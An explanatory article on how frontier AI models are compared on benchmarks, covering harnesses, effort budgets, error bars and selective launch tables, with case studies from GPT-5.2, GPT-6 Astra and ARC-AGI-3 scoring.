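# How frontier AI systems are compared with their rivals and with outside standards

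## Three ways to judge a new model: against its predecessor, its rivals or an outside standard

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers each release a new one every few months, usually with a table of test scores. Whether a score of 70% is impressive depends on how other models or people scored on the same test, and under what conditions. The comparison might be with the developer's previous model, a competitor's model, or a person who does the work for a living, and a model that is far ahead in one comparison can be only level in another.

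### The launch of GPT-5.2

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 involved all three comparisons. The model is long out of date, but its launch is well documented. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 about a month earlier, and Google had followed with Gemini 3 Pro. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Google's release led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red" and delay other projects to concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI's executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

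OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) opens with a table comparing GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking (the versions that reason at length before answering). The top row is GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which human experts compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 Thinking scores 70.9%. The GPT-5.1 column shows 38.8%, but a bracket in the cell indicates that this score belongs to GPT-5, a model from August. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* attributed the 38.8% to GPT-5 but still described the gain as the work of "just a month", when it took about four.

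The same 70.9% also compares the model with people. It is the share of comparisons in which the judges rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's, and on that basis OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". In an appendix, OpenAI reports clear wins of 49.8% for GPT-5.2 and 35.5% for GPT-5. Ties therefore make up 21 points of GPT-5.2's score and only 3 of GPT-5's, so additional ties account for more than half of the 32-point increase. In a version of the score without ties, GPT-5.2 gets 61.0% and GPT-5 gets 37.1%, which is still a large improvement.

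OpenAI claims a "new state of the art" for GPT-5.2 on several tests, which implies that it had looked at rivals' scores, but its tables list only OpenAI models and its text names no rival model. The press published the missing figures. Kahn gave GDPval scores of 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and VentureBeat, reporting from OpenAI's press briefing, printed a chart credited to OpenAI that compared GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. The briefing was apparently not the only place where the comparison appeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, described a strict "no one else exists" policy in OpenAI's official posts but pointed to Altman as an exception.

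The omission is a little odd, since the comparison with rivals also favored OpenAI, though by less. GPT-5.2 led GPT-5 by 32 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2 came out only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on a separate version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### What each comparison can answer

**Self-referential evaluation** judges a model only against the same developer's earlier models or internal targets. The developer is well placed to measure improvement, since it holds both models and can run them side by side, but improvement doesn't show whether the new model is good. For example, OpenAI reported that with GPT-5.2, the Thinking model's score on its mental-health evaluation rose from 0.684 to 0.915. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that OpenAI was improving on "pretty much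 every dimension of safety", though one score, for emotional reliance in the faster Instant model, fell slightly from 0.945 to 0.938. OpenAI's page gives no pass mark, so a parent or regulator cannot tell from the improvement whether 0.915 is enough.

**Rival comparison** measures a model against other developers' models to find which is better, which helps customers choose what to buy. A model's rank can change as soon as a competitor releases a new model, even if the model itself stays the same. The result is also purely relative, so a medical assistant can rank first among five and still be unreliable.

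To judge whether a model is good enough or safe enough, a tester needs an **external norm**, a standard set by neither the developer nor its rivals' scores. Examples include human expert performance and legal requirements. These norms take more work to establish, since somebody has to recruit the experts or write the rule, and testers often do without them. The US standards agency NIST lists the lack of human or other non-AI baselines in many evaluations among the field's open problems.

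### How a test produces a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, which appears in most launch tables of the period, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores.

The *harness* (also called a "scaffold") is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, tools, memory, retries and the loop that feeds results back to the model. It matters little on a multiple-choice test but a lot when the model has to act, for instance by repairing a program. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

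The *budget* is how much the model may use on a task, in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money. For most of its launch table, OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a reasoning effort called "xhigh" and GPT-5.1 at "high". Each was the highest setting available for that model, but the settings differ, so some of the measured improvement may come from longer thinking.

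*Elicitation* is a tester's effort to draw out a model's best performance or, in a safety test, its worst behaviour. It can involve as little as one sentence. OpenAI added a "brief, generally helpful instruction" to the prompt to boost performance on a customer-service benchmark, on which GPT-5.2 scored 98.7%. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, which is a nuisance in a product comparison but dangerous in a test for hazardous abilities.

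*Contamination* raises a score because the model saw the test or its answers in training, or found them during the test. A model can look them up during the test whenever it has web search, and Epoch AI notes that testers then have to keep a running list of sites to block. To prevent contamination in training, testers usually use a *held-out test*, whose questions are unpublished. NIST opened such a programme in July 2026, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes its datasets as inaccessible to developers. However, outsiders cannot check a held-out test's questions for errors.

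### Same conditions, or each model at its best

Suppose a tester gives two invented models, Alder and Birch, the same 100 programming tasks. In the first round, both run in the same plain harness, with one attempt and one dollar per task. Alder solves 62 and Birch solves 58. In the second round, each runs in the harness its developer built for it, with as many attempts as that harness allows. Alder solves 70 and Birch solves 78.

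The first round is a *controlled comparison*, which uses the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness for all systems. The second is a *strongest-setup comparison*, which runs each system in the setup that suits it best. Both results are correct. A company that wants to put a model inside its own software should probably pick Alder, because that software resembles the plain harness. A company buying a finished coding product should look at Birch, and so should anyone worried about how the most capable system could be misused.

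NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends always scoring every model the same way. It says that how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the tester wants to learn, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model can do. Epoch AI, however, warns that tailoring the harness to each model can tempt testers to keep adjusting it until the score goes up, and makes direct comparison harder.

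Whether GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified depends on the source of the scores. GPT-5.2 leads by 80.0% to 76.2% in The Decoder's table, but *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports that it trailed by 71.8% to 74.2% on the benchmark's official leaderboard. Effort settings may explain part of the difference, since the leaderboard entry used "high" and OpenAI had used "xhigh".

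A comparison can mislead when a developer uses the best setup for its own model but not for its rivals. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Lawrence Chan gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that its model scored 88.7% on a general-knowledge benchmark with a prompt telling it to reason step by step, and listed rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompt it used for GPT-4o but didn't make clear how this differed from the other models' setup.

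### When a gap is larger than chance

Is 0.4 points a lead at all? Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the author might have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much. For questions marked right or wrong, with a share p correct out of n questions, it is

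SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that gets 90% of 198 questions right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 4.2 points either way.

The margin on a difference between two models is wider, since both scores are uncertain. If testers scored the models independently, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models near 90%, that is about 3.0 points. The 95% margin is about 5.9 points, so two equally good models would differ by more than that on such a test about one time in twenty by chance.

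On GPQA Diamond in December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 91.9% and GPT-5.1 Thinking 88.1%. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini amounts to one question out of 198. Even the 4.3-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 falls within the margin of error, so these averages alone do not establish that OpenAI's new model was better at science questions than its old one. (If OpenAI averaged several runs, the true margin is somewhat narrower.) Similarly, Epoch AI tested one model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and settings, got averages from 74% to 80%, and could not distinguish the differences from noise.

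A tester who has both models' answers to every question can compare them more precisely with a *paired comparison*, which takes the difference on each question (+1, 0 or −1) and computes the standard error from those differences. For example, two models might both get 170 of the 198 questions right and both get 10 wrong. On the other 18, the first model alone is right on 14 and the second alone on 4. Their scores are 92.9% and 87.9%, a gap of 5.1 points. The independent formula gives a margin of 5.8 points, so the gap could be luck. But the 180 questions on which the models agree carry no information about which is better. The paired comparison gives a margin of about 4.2 points, which is smaller than the gap.

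Miller's general formula shows when this works:

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If the models tend to find the same questions hard, r is positive and the margin narrows. At a correlation of 0.5, the 5.9-point margin above becomes 4.2. If r were zero, pairing would gain nothing. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, and calls the reduction "free". It is free only to someone who holds the question-by-question results, however. A reader of two launch pages has two averages and must use the wide margin.

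A model's answers to the same question also vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers greatly reduces the noise. In its worked example, a test on which each score has a standard error of 4 points can detect a gap of 11 points between independently scored models, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

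Other errors make testers overconfident. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and a group provides less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring this grouping. Comparing many models also increases the chance of a false positive. Six models make fifteen pairs, and even if all six were equally good, a tester who checked every pair at the 95% level would find at least one "significant" gap a little over a third of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about rank are reliable only if testers compare the models question by question and correct for the number of comparisons.

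### Which comparison matters outside the test

It is harder to tell whether a gap matters than whether it is real. In particular, it is harder to tell whether comparisons with rivals explain commercial success and risk better than a developer's comparisons with its own earlier models.

Customers choose among the models on sale that month, so a company whose model has improved greatly may still lose them to a rival with a better one. Kahn reported that Anthropic had by some figures overtaken OpenAI among businesses, helped by its reputation for coding, even though OpenAI's own models were improving with every release. But existing customers also compare a new model with the one they already use. OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 available to paying users for three months, and Max Schwarzer, who led its post-training team, told VentureBeat that companies with prompts carefully tuned to an older model might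 see "small regressions".

How much a model can help an attacker depends on its abilities, regardless of how it ranks against other models. The risk that its release *adds*, however, depends on what other available systems already make possible. A developer's finding that its new model is safer than its last one does not directly establish either.

Comparing a model with both its predecessor and its rivals is informative when the results differ, as when a model improves a great deal but still trails its rivals, or barely improves but still leads them. GPT-5.2 was a mild example because it scored far higher than GPT-5 on OpenAI's own test but tied with Gemini 3 Pro on Artificial Analysis's general index.

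## Developers' own launch tables: GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, listed no competitors. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, compares the model with four rivals: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table also includes OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one rival has a score in 27 of the table's 40 rows. Astra comes first in 21 of those, ties in one and loses in five. These counts depend on which rivals and tests OpenAI chose.

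### Which rivals and which tests

Many cells in the table are empty. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of fast and cheap models, has a score in only 8 rows. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released just before Astra, has one in 17. The 13 rows with no rival scores include both tests of very long documents and three of the four science and health tests. OpenAI explains part of the science and health gap in a footnote, which says that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refused most of the questions. It doesn't explain why Opus 5 and Gemini have no scores in those rows.

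The gaps matter most for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. OpenAI introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but five of the six alignment rows contain only OpenAI models. The sixth is an internal test of safety in operating a computer, on which Astra scored 2.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 9.5% (lower is better). The difference is large, but it comes from a single test that OpenAI designed.

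OpenAI's table has no column for Meta. The AI software company Vellum pointed out that Meta had reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 on DeepSWE v1.1, a programming test that Astra leads in the table with 74.1%. Both scores are self-reported. With Meta included, Astra would have trailed in a sixth row. But DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the gap is only one or two tasks. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two independently scored models near 75% is about 11 points, and all the models in the row, including Meta's, are within 8 points of each other. The table therefore omits a competitor that was level with Astra on this test.

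OpenAI did print results that count against its model:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | not given | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 60.6% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
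| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |

Three of these losses are among the table's six coding rows, which does not fit well with OpenAI's description of Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date". Two of the three, both on FrontierCode, are by less than half a point, so "level with the best" would be fair.

Astra does better on OpenAI's own tests than on the outside indices. Eight rows in its launch table are labelled "internal". Four of these include a rival, and Astra wins all four. It loses both of the rows that come from Artificial Analysis. These six comparisons are too few to establish a bias, and the gap may only reflect that developers build tests around the work they trained their models to do. However, outsiders can't rerun an internal test. The table also omits GDPval, the test that headed the GPT-5.2 table.

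### Who ran the scores, and how

OpenAI tested its own models and says that scores are "the maximum at any effort". It named the effort setting for GPT-5.2, but for Astra, readers can't tell whether a given score came from a quick run or from the longest and most expensive one. They also can't tell whether the same rule covers the Claude and Gemini columns.

Taking the maximum also inflates scores by chance. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort settings, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the five will on average be about 1.7 points too high. That would be enough to reverse the order in the FrontierCode rows, but not in the rows with larger gaps.

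The rivals' scores come from several sources. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the *judge model*, an AI model that scores other models' outputs. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Opus 5, so the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the benchmark's creators ran the Claude model.

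The Claude scores on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, come from a modified version of the test. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote and refers readers to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's report on testing that model. The three modifications therefore appear to be Anthropic's, so it is unlikely that OpenAI devised them to handicap Claude. But OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra ran with the same modifications, so readers can't tell from the table how much of Astra's lead, 95.9% to 84.3%, is due to differences between the models rather than between the tests. On OSWorld, by contrast, OpenAI used the official settings instead of the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card.

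Most other cells carry no note on their origin, but a few are traceable. famesystems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) gives Anthropic's own results on three tests:

| Test | Fable 5.1, Anthropic | Fable 5.1, OpenAI's table | Fable 5, Anthropic | Fable 5, OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 52.6% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 42.0% | 44.5% |
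| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 31.4% | 17.1% | 17.4% |

OpenAI probably copied the scores for Fable 5.1 and got those for Fable 5 somewhere else. If so, the two adjacent Claude columns come from different setups.

Some numbers also changed after publication. Vellum took Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 57.7% for Astra and 42.0% for Fable 5 from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI's page of 5 September lists 57.9% and 44.5%. By 10 September, OpenAI had also changed Fable 5's score in *GPT-6 Astra* on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, from 87.8% to 90.2% without noting the correction. None of these changes affects which model comes first.

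A copied score also depends on the harness used to produce it, and the harness can affect scores more than the differences between models do. According to the trade publication R&D World, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.6% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Anthropic switched harnesses. That 8-point change is larger than Astra's lead over the best rival in most of the coding rows.

OpenAI's footnotes disclose several other inequalities, which don't all favour Astra:

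- On FrontierCode, Astra received an instruction to write "clean, mergeable code", to reuse existing utilities and to avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI attaches the note to Astra's scores only, and adds that it did not optimise the prompt for the test. The case resembles the step-by-step prompt in the GPT-4o launch, except that Astra still lost.
- On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol. It says this made little difference because both models are fast.
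- In the Fable columns for ExploitGym, OpenAI used scores from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. This helps Anthropic. R&D World reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1 Fable 5 refused 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has identical weights.
- On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra in a harness of its own.

The most distorted comparison is with Sol, OpenAI's own earlier model. On a new set of 20 browser vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, the table lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 5.5%, a sevenfold improvement. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. With fewer limits, Sol reached 11.5%, which reduces the improvement to a little over threefold.

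Unequal numbers of attempts have caused public disputes before. At the launch of Gemini Ultra in 2023, Google compared the model's score based on 32 sampled answers per question with a GPT-4 score obtained without such sampling. In 2025, xAI's launch charts showed Grok 3's score from a vote over 64 attempts but omitted the equivalent score for OpenAI's competing model. OpenAI avoided this problem on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, but the table compares its single-attempt score of 88.0% with Sol's single-attempt score.

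### "The world's most intelligent model" and the Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number. On version 4.1.1, Astra scores 61.2, behind all three Claude models in the table (65.7, 63.1 and 62.1) and only 0.3 points ahead of Sol. Vellum concluded that "world's most intelligent" describes OpenAI's own tables and isn't a consensus measurement. But OpenAI's table includes the index scores, so readers could have checked the claim there. The claim is defensible only if they give more weight to the 21 rows that Astra wins.

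An index also depends on somebody's choice of weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out those for version 5.0, in use by late October 2026. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter:

| Category | Test | Weight | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 |
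| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 |

Artificial Analysis calculates the index by multiplying each test score by its weight and adding up the results. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 12 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. A lead of that size would add 1.8 points to the index. The same lead on GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long documents, would add 0.6. A company that mostly needs a model to read contracts might reasonably reverse the two weights.

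Small tests with large weights also make the index noisy. For a model that scores about 60% on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, the standard error is 5.9 points, which becomes 0.9 points on the index from this test alone. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, but that doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks. A one-point difference between two models therefore means little. The AA-Briefcase score is an Elo rating, which depends on results against other models, so that part of the index is a comparison with rivals.

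Scores from different versions of an index aren't comparable because the tests differ. Artificial Analysis, for example, now lists FrontierCode 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. Suppose an index averages a coding test and a science test. An invented model, Alder, scores 80 and 60, for an index of 70, and another, Birch, scores 70 and 64, for 67. The publisher then replaces the coding test with a harder one, on which Alder scores 40 and Birch scores 50. Alder's index drops to 50 and Birch's to 57, so both models appear to have got worse and Birch now ranks higher, although neither model has changed.

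In November 2026 Google claimed an index score of 61 for its new Gemini 4 Neon. This isn't directly comparable with Astra's similar score of 61.2 in September, because Artificial Analysis had since moved to version 5 of the index.

### The launches of November 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, according to a roundup by the technology site TecAdmin (2026). The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the new model with Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Google made Carbon generally available only on 10 November, the day after Fable 5.2 came out, so the table includes a very recent rival. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic's table shows Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2, 53.9% to 51.4%, on AutomationBench, which simulates office tasks across several applications. Carbon's introductory price per token that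 month was also a quarter of Fable 5.2's.

Astra had led the same benchmark in September with 41.4%. Even if the benchmark's version changed in between, a buyer relying on OpenAI's September table would have had outdated information after two months. Anthropic's table became outdated even sooner, because OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic published the table.

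OpenAI presented its GPT-6.2 results as charts of score against cost. Mowshowitz's newsletter *thezvi* lists nine tests, including the Intelligence Index, FrontierCode 2.0 and an internal second version of GDPval. He found that in most of the charts, the best scores of the Claude and OpenAI models are similar, but the OpenAI models reach any given score at a much lower price. He also noted that OpenAI chose the charts to look that way, and that some show only OpenAI models.

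Plotting cost addresses the main weakness of "the maximum at any effort", because readers can see what each level of performance costs. A task's cost is roughly the number of tokens times the price per token. TecAdmin lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so where Astra matches Fable's score for less money, it has mostly used fewer tokens.

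The ranking can also depend on effort settings. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index at its "max" setting, but that the leading models tie at 62 at "xhigh", the next setting down. A table with one number per model would show only one of these results.

### How common the problems are

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, studied 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Only 8 of the 40 teams reran every rival model under one setup. Twenty-two took some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Most of those 22 also reran some rivals themselves, so their tables mixed the two kinds of score, much as OpenAI's does. Only 8 of the 40 reports included any test by a third party.

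Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random, stratified by year, from 64 that the documentation of a widely used software library links to. Models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, could not be selected, so the sample may understate the problem. Of the 40 reports, 28 predate 2025, and none covers the closed flagships discussed here. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each quotation they gave as evidence exists, but no human has checked the coding. The two coders agreed fairly well on these questions, with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

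*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. The results cover 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and for 98.2% of the pairs only one party had reported a score. That party was often an outside tester. For example, only 13% of the 213 results for GPT-5 came from OpenAI. Only the developer had reported scores for 15.1% of the pairs on tests in which models act as agents, and for 0.8% of the pairs on safety tests.

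Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. For GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Differences in setup are a likely cause, but readers usually can't check because 96.5% of results were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer.

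The disagreement rate deserves some caution. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so small tests will exceed it more easily. The researchers also matched different names for the same benchmark automatically, and in a sample of 200 the matching was right only 77.4% of the time. Mistaking two different tests for one would create false disagreements. Their collection is also incomplete because it depends on what contributors submit.

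*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how well leading developers document their safety tests, which neither study above does. It looks at three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares each developer's report on its chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a reporting standard that covers, for instance, how many questions a test has, how the developer elicited the model's performance and how human experts scored.

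At least one of the reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single test met that many. The best-documented test met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in OpenAI's report, 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google's. None of the three developers gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or stated what result would have changed its conclusion.

Two of their examples show how missing information can change what a result means. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, a self-referential evaluation that showed modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

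The other example is a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggested no increase in a potentially dangerous ability. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had apparently hidden the improvement.

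Reed and colleagues picked companies that were already among the most open, and covered only three reports and one kind of risk. They also helped write STREAM, and acknowledge that applying it takes judgement. To limit this problem, two of them usually rated each test independently, and they sent the results to the companies for comment.

### Evidence that developers report honestly

Gaps in documentation don't imply that the scores are false. Epoch AI compared scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight models, one per developer:

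| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large inflation of scores, but it can't rule out slight inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the check could only detect a discrepancy of roughly 4 to 6 points in any one model. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the seven scores that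 developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. The standard error of that average is about 1.0, so the difference could be due to chance or slight inflation.

Scores also agree more easily on GPQA Diamond because the harness matters little on multiple-choice questions. Frontier models have since come close to the test's ceiling. R&D World reports that Anthropic considers it saturated and plans to stop publishing scores on it. In OpenAI's September table, even Gemini 3.8 Flash gets 95.3%, against Astra's 96.0%. The tests that now separate the leading models mostly require them to write software or operate a computer, and Epoch AI's check covered none of those tests.

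## One model, two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 puzzle games in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

### What the games require

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

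ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 more for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that plays them. The foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones.

The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with a person. For each level the model completes, the score is

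S = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. A model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

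Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves. A model finishes the first two levels in 10 moves each and the next two in 20 moves each, then fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The weighted sum is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75, and the weights total 15, so the model scores 31.7% for the game even though it completed four of the five levels.

Scoring counts only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation is not counted, so a model can think for any length of time before a move without losing credit.

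### The human baseline

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and tested them in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with no instructions and only one attempt. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by number of moves and used the median as the baseline. (With an even number of people, it took the slower of the middle two.)

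ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so on hard levels the baseline comes from the more able or persistent players. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI was explaining its own model's low score at the time, but the scoring rule makes it clear that the average would be well below 100%.

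### What each harness keeps between turns

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, with no tools, and excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. ARC Prize had found that these harnesses could raise scores on particular games without making the model better at new ones. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

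Even a test with "no harness" needs software to send the model each grid and decide what it can see of earlier turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes how ARC Prize's software did this:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid, with a record of earlier moves and the model's brief notes on them.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends in an action.
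3. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record, but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so a record that includes every grid in full can hold at most about 42 grids. A person needs about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

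OpenAI found that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was working out the game from scratch on every turn. The company then turned on two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. *Compaction* summarises older material when the record gets too long, instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

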